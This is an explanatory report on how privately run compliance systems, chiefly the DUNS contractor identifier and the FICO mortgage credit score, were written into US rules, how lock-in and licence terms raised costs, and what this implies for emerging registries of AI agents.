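# Private compliance infrastructure built before the rule and its effect on AI regulation

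## What it means to build a compliance system before the rule

In 1963 Dun & Bradstreet, an American company that sells information about businesses, began giving each business in its files a nine-digit number. It wanted computers to be able to tell businesses apart, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unique Identification Codes for Federal Contractors* (2017). No law required the number, but the US government began using it in the 1970s to keep track of its suppliers. In 1998 the government wrote the Data Universal Numbering System, or DUNS, by name into the regulation that governs federal purchasing. From 2003 a company generally needed a DUNS number to win a federal contract. The 1998 and 2003 dates come from the Government Accountability Office's *Government Is Analyzing Alternatives for Contractor Identification Numbers* (2012).

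Private compliance infrastructure is a registry, identifier, score, certificate or checking service that a private body runs and that others use to show they meet a requirement. Examples include DUNS, the credit score that a US mortgage lender checks, and the certificate that lets a browser trust a website. A regulator adopts such a system by making it part of a rule, whether by naming it, citing it, rewarding its use or requiring it in government purchasing. Companies have begun to build registries and identity checks for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and act on outside services for a person or organisation, while governments are still working out what to require of these agents. If the older pattern holds, some of those products will end up in law, on terms that will be hard to change afterwards.

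### Why companies build first

The most obvious motive is to sell something. Dun & Bradstreet had a commercial business in company data long before any regulation mentioned it. Other builders want to reduce fraud that hurts their own business. Online shops lose customers if shoppers cannot tell a real site from an impostor, so sellers and browser makers have a reason to want certificates whatever the law requires.

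Two further motives concern the law itself, and they have opposite aims. A company may build a checking system so that legislators see no need to act. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision, that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would protect the railroads from "hasty and crude legislation". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the letter and point out that it proves only what one interested observer expected. Olney was writing about a public body, but a private registry could protect an industry in the same way if legislators took its existence as a sign that somebody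 was dealing with the problem.

Or a company may want the law, if the law suits it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that any industry with enough political power will try to use the state to keep out rivals. He cited Texas and Louisiana, which in the early 1930s let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroads. A company whose product becomes the legal requirement gets a milder form of that advantage. One of Dun & Bradstreet's competitors complained to GAO that thousands of firms had to give Dun & Bradstreet their details to register for federal work, while its rivals had to find the same information at their own expense.

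Outsiders can rarely be sure why a compliance system was built, and one system can serve several motives. The motive doesn't affect how hard the system is to leave later, but a charge of regulatory capture depends on it.

### How a private system enters a rule

Regulators have five main routes of adoption.

- Naming the product. The 1998 purchasing rule specified DUNS, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the government's DUNS contract, concluded that it could not invite competing bids while the name stayed in the rule.
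- Incorporation by reference, which makes an outside document binding by citing it in a law or regulation instead of printing its text. A safety agency that orders factories to follow an engineering society's boiler code has done this without writing a line about boilers.
- Safe harbour, a legal provision that shields from liability, or presumes compliant, anyone who follows a stated standard. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah give organisations a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security follows a recognised framework, according to Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*.
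- Licensing private certifiers. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose this for AI: a government would set the outcomes it wants, license several private regulators that can achieve them, and oblige AI companies to buy supervision from one of their choice.
- Purchasing requirements. Federal contractors had to fall in line with the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, although the framework is still voluntary for private industry at large.

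A single document can follow several of these routes. NIST published its framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance. According to Liu, officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions in 2016, before anyone had ordered agencies to use it. A presidential order in 2017, with a memo from the White House budget office, then gave agencies 90 days to report on how they were implementing it, with their technology budgets at stake. Contractors followed, and then the state safe-harbour laws. Congress never made the framework compulsory for private firms. Liu contrasts this with the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary blueprint from 2012 that needed a statute to bind anyone, because the government was not a customer of the companies concerned. The 2015 draft bill found no sponsor. NIST is a public body with nothing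 to sell, but if a private company had owned the framework, each of those steps would have brought that company customers.

A regulator has the least room when its rule names a product. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government replaced DUNS in its purchasing regulation with "unique entity identifier" in 2016 so that other suppliers might one day compete, though it was not yet ready to give up DUNS. Licensing can leave much more room, but only if several certifiers exist and companies can move between them. Hadfield and Clark require both in their scheme. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the AI developers that such a scheme would regulate.

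### Lock-in and its arithmetic

A switching cost is the one-off cost of moving from one system to another. Klemperer explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2004) that it arises whenever a buyer has made an investment specific to the current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. For a government identifier, those investments include database fields, forms, staff guidance and years of records filed under the old number. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep users or a regulator on a system they would not choose if they were starting again.

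In a teaching example from the Tuck School of Business, changing long-distance phone companies costs a customer $100, so the current company can overcharge by up to $99 in present value and the customer still won't gain by leaving.

A regulator pays the overcharge every year, with no fixed end, so the sum needs a discount rate. Let S be the switching cost, r the yearly discount rate, and P the yearly premium, meaning what the incumbent system costs each year above an equally good alternative. A payment of P every year without end is worth P / r today. Leaving costs S, once. Leaving therefore pays only when P / r is greater than S, which is to say when

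P > r × S

If, for illustration, S is $200 million and r is 5%, then r × S is $10 million a year. At a premium of $9 million a year, staying costs $180 million in present value and leaving costs $200 million, so a regulator who calculates correctly stays and pays the premium. The incumbent can keep the regulator as long as its premium stays under $10 million a year, even if its rivals are just as good and charge less.

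That result assumes an official who counts savings forever. An official who counts only the next ten years, at the same 5%, would recover the $200 million only if the premium exceeded about $26 million a year, so a shorter horizon makes lock-in worse.

S also grows as agencies build more systems around the identifier. GSA identified about 80 federal data systems that held DUNS information and would need changing if the government moved to another number. Suppose, to keep the invented total, that each would cost $2.5 million to convert. Each new system then adds $2.5 million to S and $125,000 to the yearly premium that the government will tolerate, so twenty more would raise the ceiling from $10 million to $12.5 million. This can happen without anyone making a bad decision, because it is convenient for an agency building a new database to use a number that every contractor already has. Whoever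 negotiates the next contract then faces the higher ceiling.

Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Switching Costs*, reach nearly the same figure from a model of internet providers. Their lasting mark-up over cost is r / (1 + r) × S, which is slightly lower because customers pay at the start of each period. With the invented figures, it comes to about $9.5 million. Customers in their model do not lose overall, because sellers compete for each new customer with an opening discount of S, which exactly offsets the later mark-ups. Varian argues elsewhere that competition to win customers can benefit them even if they end up locked in. Klemperer, however, finds that the early discount often fails to make up for the later prices.

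The prospects are worse still for adoption by rule. A regulator that writes an existing product into its requirements without a contest takes on the mark-up and never receives the discount. It is hard to establish whether DUNS fits this description. Federal payments rose from about $1 million in 2002 to an average of $19 million a year under the 2010 contract, but the government was buying many more services by then, so the increase does not measure P.

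Lock-in does not prove that adoption was a mistake. Officials chose DUNS in 1996 chiefly because businesses at home and abroad already used it, and Dun & Bradstreet's *D-U-N-S Number* (2013) counts more than 200 government, trade and industry organisations that recommended or required it by 2011. An identifier becomes more useful as more people use it. The drawback is what Klemperer calls "excess early power", in which the first users' preferences count for more than those of later users. Economists still dispute whether the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, beat a better layout. Klemperer argues that, whichever layout was superior, the market never fairly tested the option of waiting for a better one. The first users of private compliance infrastructure are usually commercial customers, and the regulator comes later, with needs they did not share.

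### Capture, and how to tell it from reliance on expertise

Regulatory capture requires bad faith from someone, while lock-in does not. The idea of capture goes back to Stigler, who held that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article. Stigler proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from who gained and who lost. Carpenter and Moss, drawing on the economist Roger Noll, object that this method nearly always leads to a culprit, because any rule shifts money from some people to others.

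Under their own, stricter definition, regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, and when the industry's own intent and action brought this about. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show who gained, who acted to bring the change about, and whether the public interest lost. On the second point, the evidence has to show that the industry's action plausibly caused a good part of the change.

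The Texas and Louisiana truck limits come close to meeting the test. The railroads gained, and Stigler considers their part in the regulation beyond dispute. As for the public, a heavy truck does the same damage to a road however many railroad stations it serves, so the limits cannot have been there to protect the roads. (The regulated industry here was trucking, but Carpenter and Moss allow that other interests can capture a rule too.)

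By contrast, DUNS is a case of lock-in without capture, if GAO's account is right. Dun & Bradstreet gained from the government's choice of its number, and GSA believed that the company's effective monopoly had contributed to higher prices, which is at least some loss to the public. But GAO attributes the choice to officials' own reasons, mainly that the number was already widely used.

Evidence on the second question is the hardest to get, and plausible stories fill the gap. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms had stopped pressing for changes to the US limits on workplace cotton dust once they had met them, presumably because the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule's stability could equally come from inertia, the general difficulty of changing American policy, or broad public support. The same caution applies to any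 company that defends a rule built around its product, because defending a rule is weak evidence that the company steered it before it was adopted.

The third question needs a standard for the public interest, and people disagree about what that is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests the statute's goals as one workable benchmark. The loss can also be partial. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new one. For weak capture, they recommend limiting the industry's influence and keeping the rule.

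Ordinary reliance on outside expertise does not meet every condition for capture, usually because nobody steered the rule and the public got what it wanted. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. Hadfield and Clark see no need for democratic oversight there, since everybody agreed that boilers should not explode. They object when governments let private committees decide questions on which people reasonably differ, such as what counts as discrimination by an AI system. They call the result a "democratic deficit", which can arise without any steering by industry.

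### Five questions for any case

Applied to a particular system, the arithmetic and the test for capture come down to five questions.

1. Who built it? The answer includes what the builder wanted: customers, less fraud, no law, or a law of a certain kind.
2. How was it adopted? A rule that names a product shuts out competitors from the start, while a rule that describes a function can admit them later.
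3. On what terms? These cover the price and the licence, and whether the owner can raise either once others depend on it, as the holder of a patent in a required standard may try to do.
4. Who could overrule it? In 2008 an association of state auditors complained to the White House budget office that Dun & Bradstreet was accountable to no government authority, although DUNS numbers played a vital part in identifying whom the government paid.
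5. Was exit possible? A right to leave is worth little if S is too large for anyone to use it. GAO's suggestion for DUNS was to run a government-owned number alongside the private one for an extended period, so that agencies could put off much of the cost of switching and the government could introduce competition later.

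## The DUNS number in US federal contracting

The US government once had its own identification number for contractors but gave it up for Dun & Bradstreet's DUNS number. The government first contracted for DUNS numbers in 1978, according to GAO. In July 1989, officials who wanted a government-owned number announced that agencies would ask firms competing for contracts above $25,000 for a Contractor Establishment Code. The Congressional Research Service found that the preface to the final rule, published in the Federal Register in December 1992, described DUNS as "currently being phased out".

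The government owned the code, but Dun & Bradstreet ran the database behind it under contract. That database was a much smaller copy of the company's own worldwide file. After a review in 1994, officials chose to return to DUNS, issuing an interim rule in December 1996 and a final rule in 1998. DUNS was widely used in commerce, and they believed it offered the only reliable way to match records across different numbering systems. In 2006 the government added that Dun & Bradstreet had a mature business in tracing corporate ownership and that the government had "no desire to compete with that line of work".

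An official could sensibly prefer the original to a small copy run by the same firm. But the main reasons on record concern coverage and convenience, not who would own the data or what would happen if the government changed its mind again.

The White House budget office then extended the requirement beyond contractors, to grant applicants in 2003 and to recipients of loans and other assistance in 2008. The Transparency Act of 2006 ordered a public website that would identify the recipient of every federal award and its parent company, and the budget office chose DUNS as the identifier. The government's register of would-be recipients grew from 403,000 organisations in January 2006 to about 625,000 in 2012. Most of the 60-odd agencies that used the shared purchasing systems also built DUNS into their own payment and contract-writing software. GAO recommended the number in a 2005 checklist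 for federal financial systems, though it later became the arrangement's best-known critic.

### What the payments bought

GSA paid Dun & Bradstreet $734,560 in fiscal year 2002 and about $27 million in 2010. Payments fell to $5.6 million in 2011 because GSA deferred $14 million to the following year, so the average of $19 million a year is a better guide than any single year's figure. The contract behind that average was sole-source, meaning GSA awarded it without competition. It ran for three years from June 2010, with five optional years after that, and by 2012 its value had reached as much as $154 million.

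Dun & Bradstreet's monopoly probably does not explain most of the rise in GSA's payments to the company since 2002. Until 2004 GSA paid by the number of registered companies. A new contract in 2007 replaced that with a fixed price for access to Dun & Bradstreet's business data, partly because the company wanted compensation for letting the government publish information that it normally sold. GSA officials told GAO that assigning numbers and running a help desk accounted for about 20% of the later price. By that estimate, those services cost about $3.8 million a year. The other 80% paid mainly for verification, which checks a business's name and address and watches for changes, and for corporate linkage, which shows who owns whom.

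GSA paid roughly $26 per registered organisation in 2006 and $30 in 2012, so its total bill grew after 2006 mostly because more organisations registered. The earlier increase, from $1.1 million in 2004 to $10.5 million in 2006, is harder to explain. GAO links it to the Transparency Act, but these payments came before the 2007 contract that put the Act into effect.

The best evidence of a mark-up is a price comparison GSA made in 2008. Officials talked to a competitor of Dun & Bradstreet, found Dun & Bradstreet's prices relatively high, and used this to negotiate a 25% reduction in the 2010 contract. If the whole reduction was mark-up, the mark-up was about $6 million a year at the new contract's scale. It could have been lower, since GSA gave a longer contract and some administrative changes in return, or higher, since officials still expected a competition to bring prices down further.

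The DUNS number was also worth more to Dun & Bradstreet than its share of the bill suggests. The purchasing regulation required only the number, but the government also needed ownership data that matched it, and GSA explained in a 2010 notice that Dun & Bradstreet did not license its linkage work to third parties. Requiring the number therefore more or less decided who would sell the government the data, which was the more expensive part of the package.

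### The licence

Contractors got their DUNS numbers free, and GSA paid for a licence to use the numbers and their associated data. Two of the licence's terms caused most of the harm.

One was a field-of-use clause, which limits what a buyer may use licensed material for. The government could keep Dun & Bradstreet's data only in GSA's shared award systems and agencies' purchasing systems, and could use it only for acquisition. Any other use, even for government business, required a contract change or a new contract.

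In 2009 the terms of GSA's contract for corporate linkage data kept defense officials from fully answering a request from Congress. Congress wanted the total value of Defense Department contracts, over ten years, with companies that had been indicted, settled charges, or been fined or convicted for contract fraud. The Justice Department's fraud records had no DUNS numbers, so the officials searched the contract database by company name. They needed the linkage data to find parent companies, but GSA's contract did not cover using the data for a fraud report, so they missed some parent companies and some of the contract dollars.

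Agencies that wanted the data for other work had to pay again. The Small Business Administration bought its own licence to oversee loans, and other agencies bought licences to detect visa fraud or assess air cargo. The Congressional Research Service counted 39 agencies that reported doing business with Dun & Bradstreet between fiscal years 2011 and 2015. The public had even less access, and in 2014 GSA began masking four items about parent and headquarters companies in a public data feed because its contract did not allow their release, according to Federal News Network's *Dump DUNS?* (2014).

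The other damaging term was a data-deletion clause. If the contract ended, GSA could keep the nine-digit numbers but would have to delete associated data, including business names and addresses. When a company registering for federal work entered its DUNS number, the system imported its name and address from Dun & Bradstreet's database, so GSA treated those details as licensed data. GSA was not sure that it could use the data, before deleting it, to match each company to a new number. Two competitors told GAO that they did not require their customers to delete anything, though GAO could not tell what terms they would put in a formal contract.

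The Recovery Accountability and Transparency Board, which oversaw spending under the 2009 economic stimulus, let its DUNS licence lapse in 2014 as "too expensive". The government and the public then lost identifier data on billions of dollars of stimulus and disaster spending, according to *Government Ending Contractor ID Monopoly* by Sean Moulton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The lapse showed on a small scale what could happen if the government left DUNS.

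GSA had never tried to negotiate these terms. Officials said they had won the 25% discount by asking for one, and that they had not raised data rights in the same talks. GAO recommended in 2012 that GSA raise them, and GSA agreed. By September 2015 the discussions were still going on, and GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented".

### Why GSA could not hold a competition

In 2009 GSA asked publicly whether other companies could supply identifiers. Two companies besides Dun & Bradstreet responded, and GSA judged one of them a viable competitor. But the purchasing regulation still named DUNS, so officials drafted an amendment. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, whose members are GSA, the budget office, the Defense Department and NASA, recommended suspending the amendment until there was a full analysis of cost and schedule.

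Nobody had done that cost analysis. Shortly afterwards GSA signed the 2010 contract, which could run for eight years. It justified the lack of competition on the ground that the regulation required DUNS numbers and only Dun & Bradstreet sold them. The government had written that regulation itself, and the requirement stayed in place because the government had not done the cost analysis.

The council had a point, since several agencies had warned that replacing the number could be expensive. But it treated deleting the product's name from the regulation and replacing the product as a single decision. The government could delete the name and keep using DUNS, as it did for more than five years after it finally deleted the name in 2016. It could have done the same in 2010 and put off the cost study until the decision to switch.

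The wording did further harm outside GSA. One competitor told GAO that some officials took the purchasing rule to mean that they needed DUNS numbers in other settings too. One agency had specified DUNS numbers when it invited open bids for a new database, and the competitor said this meant only Dun & Bradstreet could win.

A second inquiry, in 2011, drew six responses, none of which offered a fully non-proprietary alternative. This time GSA decided that it would gain little by replacing one proprietary number with another, because each change would disrupt the same systems again. That left DUNS or a government-owned number. GSA planned to finish its study of the options by September 2012, but later told the Congressional Research Service that it had never meant to make the report public. Bill Woods, who led the GAO audit, said in an interview for Federal News Network's *GSA considers alternatives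 to track contractors* that the issue of a proprietary system had existed since the late 1970s and "could have been foreseen a number of years ago".

### The exit, 2014 to 2022

The government began by collecting some of the ownership data itself. The Defense Department already had its own identifier, the Commercial and Government Entity (CAGE) code, which it devised between 1945 and 1950 to catalogue items and later used for suppliers as well. From November 2014, most companies bidding for federal contracts had to have a CAGE code and report the codes of their immediate and highest-level owners. The government had previously relied on Dun & Bradstreet to establish ownership, but it noted in the rule's preface that the firm's method was proprietary and did not necessarily fit the rule's definitions.

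At the end of September 2016, GSA announced on the same day that the purchasing regulation would no longer name DUNS and that Dun & Bradstreet had agreed to new contract terms. Youel Page (2016) set out the terms on GSA's behalf in *GSA and Dun & Bradstreet renegotiate contract to increase data availability*. Federal agencies could use the data for analysis beyond acquisition and keep it if another company took over, and outside companies could reuse a subset of it commercially. Scott Amey, in POGO's *GSA Learns Lessons from Lost Recovery Board Data*, called the right to keep the data "a huge get for Uncle Sam".

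GSA could still have ended up with another private number. Its 2018 invitation to bid did not bar the winner from keeping its numbers and data proprietary, or from charging outsiders for access, as a GSA spokesman confirmed in Nextgov's *For the First Time in 20 Years, GSA Opens Bids* (2018). GSA avoided this by having SAM.gov, the government's own registration site, generate the new Unique Entity Identifier, while a contractor only checked that each applicant was a real and distinct organisation. The accounting firm Ernst & Young won the checking contract, worth $41.8 million over one year and four optional years (GSA, 2019). A GSA official, Memi Whitehead, told Federal News Network in March 2022 that because the number now belonged to the government, GSA could replace the contractor at any time and the "governmentwide change only has to happen once".

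Replacing the DUNS number was difficult. It has nine digits, while the new identifier has twelve characters and mixes letters with numbers, so programmers had to alter every system that recorded a payment or an award. Officials outside GSA compared the job to fixing the year 2000 computer bug. The budget office set a deadline of December 2020, then extended it by 16 months to April 2022. Nextgov's *Administration Adds 16 Months to Transition from DUNS to Unique ID* (2020) explains that updates to two of the four main systems were not due until the month of the original deadline, and that agencies were expected to need until June 2022 to test them. Covid-19 had also drawn staff away.

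Agencies' main request was to run DUNS and its replacement side by side, and they did so for a little over six months. GAO had proposed a similar but longer overlap in 2012. GSA's systems stopped using DUNS on 4 April 2022.

### What the switch cost, and what went wrong

Public records show only part of the cost. Besides the Ernst & Young contract, GSA gave Dun & Bradstreet another sole-source award of $67.8 million on 23 December 2020 to continue its services, according to GSA's *Dun & Bradstreet Subscription Services* (2021). The notice states no term, so the award can't be converted to a yearly price and compared with the old $19 million. Not all of this money was a switching cost, since the government would have paid Dun & Bradstreet something anyway. The largest item was probably recoding and testing, which was paid for from many separate budgets, including those of contractors and state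 governments. So S, the switching cost in the lock-in inequality, is still unknown even though the government has paid it.

The saving is uncertain too. The Open Contracting Partnership's *A new open corporate ID means one less barrier* reports that yearly operating costs fell from more than $19 million to about $8 million. But Ernst & Young was hired to validate organisations, while the old contract also included ownership data and a range of software. A lasting saving of the full $11 million a year would justify a one-off cost of up to $220 million at a 5% discount rate. A like-for-like comparison would show a smaller saving and so justify a lower cost.

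Replacing the DUNS number caused less trouble than validating companies again. Even companies that had been on file with Dun & Bradstreet for years had to prove their names and addresses. Crowell & Moring's *SAM Transition to UEI Plagued with Registration Processing Delays* (2022) reports that, according to the government's help desk, limits on data rights stopped SAM.gov from using details that Dun & Bradstreet had already validated. This explanation is hard to reconcile with GSA's claims about the 2016 deal, unless the government had the right to keep the old data but not to validate companies with it. A buyer needs both rights to be able to change suppliers.

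Federal News Network found that by November 2022 as many as 50,000 companies and grant recipients were waiting for a manual review of their details. GSA called this a snapshot and said few cases had been open for more than two months. More than 373,000 organisations had completed the process. About 80% of organisations had passed without manual review, but for the rest, an error as small as an extra space beside an ampersand could take weeks to fix. A trade association for contractors said some of its members could not bid for work or collect payment for work already done. The Defense Department temporarily let its buyers deal with companies whose registration was incomplete, and GSA extended existing registrations automatically.

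The licence was only partly to blame for the delays. GSA admitted that it had received far more requests than it expected, and one executive complained that companies had to log in every five days or lose their place in the queue. Better planning would have shortened the delays even if the data rights had stayed the same.

### What the government owns now, and what it still buys

Now that the government owns the identifier, it can run checks that the old licence hindered. GAO's *Federal Data* (2026) matched award records for 2023 and 2024 against the government's list of excluded parties and found 2,074 awards to recipients who were on the list at the time. A match doesn't prove that an award was improper. GAO could not match most entries on the exclusion list, because the list does not always require the new identifier. The government can close that gap without an outside company's permission.

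Older records in FPDS, the federal contract database, are still under licence. Its *Limitation on Permissible Use of Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. (D&B) Data* covers contracts awarded before 4 April 2022. Users must credit Dun & Bradstreet and may not copy its data in bulk. Federal agencies may use the data for acquisition and for managing and reporting awards. These rights are broader than those in the original clause, but narrower than Youel Page implied in 2016 by saying the government's use was "no longer restrained".

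Agencies also continue to buy new data from the company, often without competition. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent* (2024) announced a sole-source order, running to March 2028, for financial analysis of contractors, because "only one awardee" could supply it at the quality required. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Notice of Intent to Limit Sources* (2026) proposed to connect Dun & Bradstreet's data to systems at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Defense Health Agency planned a sole-source subscription for company reports. GovConInABox's *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc*, a profile drawn from federal spending data, lists 543 awards worth $168.5 million in total between April 2022 and November 2025. That total covers every agency, so it isn't comparable to GSA's earlier figure of $19 million a year.

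An agency that buys a credit report because it finds it useful can cancel the subscription without rebuilding its purchasing system, so most of this business carries far less risk than DUNS did. Food safety is closer to the old pattern. The FDA requires food facilities to give a "unique facility identifier" when they register. The term doesn't name a company, but the identifier the FDA has recognised for this purpose is the DUNS number.

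## Credit bureaus and the FICO score in US mortgages

Dun & Bradstreet grew out of an agency founded in 1841 to report on whether merchants paid their debts. By the end of that century, similar agencies were reporting on shoppers. Merchants in a town pooled what they knew about their customers, a local credit bureau kept the records, and bureaus in different towns traded them. Retail Credit Company, founded in Atlanta in 1899, began with lists for shopkeepers and later did much of its business with insurers, which also wanted to know about applicants' drinking. It renamed itself Equifax in 1975. The other two national bureaus are TransUnion and Experian. Experian now also runs a registry of AI agents.

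By the late 1960s the bureaus held files on more than 100 million Americans. Few people saw their own file, because the bureaus' contracts usually forbade lenders from showing it to them. A person who was denied a loan because a stranger's debt had been mistakenly listed in their file might never learn why.

### What Congress did in 1970

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 left these files in private hands and set rules for them. A bureau could release a report only for listed purposes, such as lending, insurance and hiring. It had to drop most negative information after seven years and follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". People gained the right to learn what was in their files and to dispute it, and the bureau had to investigate disputes. A lender who turned someone down because of a report had to say so and name the bureau.

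In return, the Act shielded the bureaus from most lawsuits for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over what they disclosed under it, unless they had acted with malice or wilful intent. Amendments in 1996 put duties on the lenders who supply the data, and amendments in 2003 gave everyone a free yearly report from each national bureau.

Several European central banks have created public registers of borrowers, but Congress did not. It also did not require lenders to consult a credit bureau. The companies that buy most American mortgages added that requirement later.

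### How often the files are wrong

The Act requires bureaus to follow careful procedures but doesn't require their files to be correct, so a bureau can comply and still hold many errors. The best measurement of these errors came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2012. Its researchers recruited 1,001 people whose credit scores roughly matched the spread in the population, reviewed all three bureaus' reports with each of them, and helped them dispute anything that might affect their credit. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, then rescored the corrected files.

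About 26% of the participants found at least one potentially important error. Bureaus changed a report for 21% after a dispute, and 13% had a score change. About 5% moved into a better risk band, which could mean a cheaper car loan. Among the roughly 200 million people on file, 5% would be about 10 million.

The study could have overcounted errors, because a bureau may delete an item simply because the lender never answered its query. It could also have undercounted them, because participants could miss mistakes. In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC went back to 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved, and 84 still thought at least one item was wrong.

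Newer surveys have reported higher figures than the FTC's. In 2021 the consumer organisation Consumer Reports asked nearly 6,000 volunteers to check their credit reports, and 34% found an error. Most of these errors were wrong personal details, and only 11% of volunteers found a mistake about an account. In a similar exercise in 2024, 44% found an error. The FTC's figures are still the better guide, because people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer and neither survey recalculated anyone's score.

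A bureau's own computers can also introduce errors. In 2022, a coding error at Equifax shifted scores by 25 points or more for about 300,000 people, by the company's count. A lender that relied only on Equifax would have had no warning.

### How the score became a requirement

Fair Isaac, founded in 1956, first built scoring formulas for individual lenders. In 1989 it introduced a general-purpose score that anyone could compute from a bureau's file. The three bureaus hold different data, so one person usually has three different FICO scores.

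Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and bundle them into securities for investors. Congress chartered both companies, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates them and has controlled them since 2008. In the mid-1990s they began telling lenders to use FICO scores, and for decades one version, now called Classic FICO, was the only score they accepted. To sell them a loan, a lender also had to buy a "tri-merge" report, which combines the files and scores from all three bureaus. As with DUNS, lenders adopted the system because their buyers required it, although here the buyers were companies rather than government agencies.

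FICO, formerly Fair Isaac, disputes that Fannie and Freddie's requirement made its score successful. In defending its 2025 royalty, the company argued that Fannie and Freddie chose a score lenders already treated as the standard, and that most lenders not bound by the requirement use it too. It added that mortgage originations account for only about 1% of the FICO scores used in consumer credit decisions.

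The history is plausible, and it resembles the government's reasons for choosing DUNS. But the 1% figure looks different beside FICO's accounts. *FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing* (Ehsan, 2026) puts mortgages at 58% of FICO's scores revenue in the quarter the company reported in November 2026. A score may be worth more on a mortgage than on a store card because the loan is larger. Even so, FICO earns most of its score revenue in the one market where the largest buyers made its score compulsory.

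### What a score costs

A price history kept by a company that resells credit reports, Certified Credit's *FICO Score Initiatives & Updates* (2026), gives these charges for each mortgage score:

| Period | FICO's charge per score |
|---|---|
| Until about 2022 | roughly $0.50 to $0.60 |
| 2023 | $0.60 to $2.75, depending on the lender's size |
| 2024 | $3.50 |
| 2025 | $4.95 |
| 2026 | $10, or $4.95 plus $33 if the loan closes |

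FICO says its royalty stayed flat for so long because its distribution agreements with the bureaus prevented it from raising the royalty, and renegotiating them took years. So a contract between private companies kept the price low for decades while lenders were locked in. Fannie and Freddie had made the score compulsory without limiting its price, so once the contract changed, nothing in their rules prevented an increase.

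Bill Pulte, FHFA's director, wrote in September 2026 that FICO had raised the price of a score by 1,800% since 2020, which matches a rise from about 53 cents to $10. Those amounts are what FICO collects. Lenders' costs probably rose by a smaller percentage, because the bureaus were already adding mark-ups to the old royalty.

FICO's direct licence lets resellers calculate scores themselves instead of buying them through the bureaus. On its page for the licence, FICO says the 2026 price of $10 "represents no increase", since the bureaus charged that much on average in 2025. Equifax (2025) called it a doubling, from $4.95 to $10. Both can be right, because a lender who paid $10 in 2025 could still pay $10 in 2026, but FICO now keeps the half that used to go to the bureaus. In the quarter Ehsan reports, FICO's mortgage revenue rose 72% while volume fell by high single digits, so its revenue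 per unit of volume rose by roughly 85% to 90%.

Under the second plan, the $33 fee applies to each score for each borrower. Inman calculated that the cost for one person is $14.85 to check rates with a lender and close to $114 if the loan goes through. A couple applying together needs six scores.

| | Loan does not close | Loan closes |
|---|---|---|
| $10 per score | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| $4.95 per score plus $33 | $29.70 | $227.70 |

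The second plan costs an average of $4.95 + $33 × p per score, where p is the share of scored applications that end in a loan. That is less than $10 only if p is below about 15%. The comparison is a little unfair to FICO because the closing fee also replaces the fees lenders paid to reissue the score to mortgage insurers and others, according to American Banker's *FICO's new pricing program met with cautious optimism*. If each reissue cost $10, a closed loan would need almost three reissues per score before the second plan became cheaper.

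FICO's main reply to complaints about price is that its royalty is a tiny part of the bill. Defending its 2025 price, it said the royalty was about 0.2% of average closing costs of $6,000, and that the bureaus and resellers set and keep everything above $4.95. The couple in the example would pay FICO 1% of $6,000 under the first plan and nearly 4% under the second. These shares are still small, which helps explain how the price could rise so far, since a buyer is unlikely to give up a house over $60. Fannie, Freddie and FHFA decide which scores count but do not pay for them, so FHFA has less reason to calculate the cost of lock-in than GSA had with DUNS.

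### Opening the market

Congress tried to end the exclusive arrangement in 2018 with the Credit Score Competition Act, which required FHFA to set up a process for approving other scores. In October 2022 FHFA approved FICO 10T, a newer FICO model, and VantageScore 4.0, from a company the three bureaus own. Both follow how a borrower's balances change over time.

FHFA first planned to make lenders supply both new scores with every loan and to retire Classic FICO in late 2025. It also planned, as part of the same reform, to let lenders use two bureaus instead of three, according to Inman's *Rollout of new mortgage credit scoring models pushed back* (2025). In January 2025 Fannie and Freddie dropped the late-2025 date. According to Certified Credit, the main obstacle was that FICO had not released the historical 10T scores that lenders needed for testing. FICO did not agree to release them until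 December 2025. The delay held back FICO's own new model, but it also kept Classic FICO compulsory while its price rose from $3.50 to $4.95 and then $10.

In July 2025 Pulte announced on X that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 "effective today". They could not, because Fannie, Freddie, lenders and investors all had to update their systems and policies, and Classic FICO stayed compulsory for another nine months. Fannie and Freddie began accepting VantageScore loans from approved lenders after a joint announcement with the housing department on 22 April 2026. According to FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026), they had not introduced new scoring models in decades. A pilot with up to 50 lenders ran from 1 May, and on 4 September Pulte opened the score to every lender (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). By then,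 more than 9% of the mortgages the two companies had securitised since the pilot began had used it.

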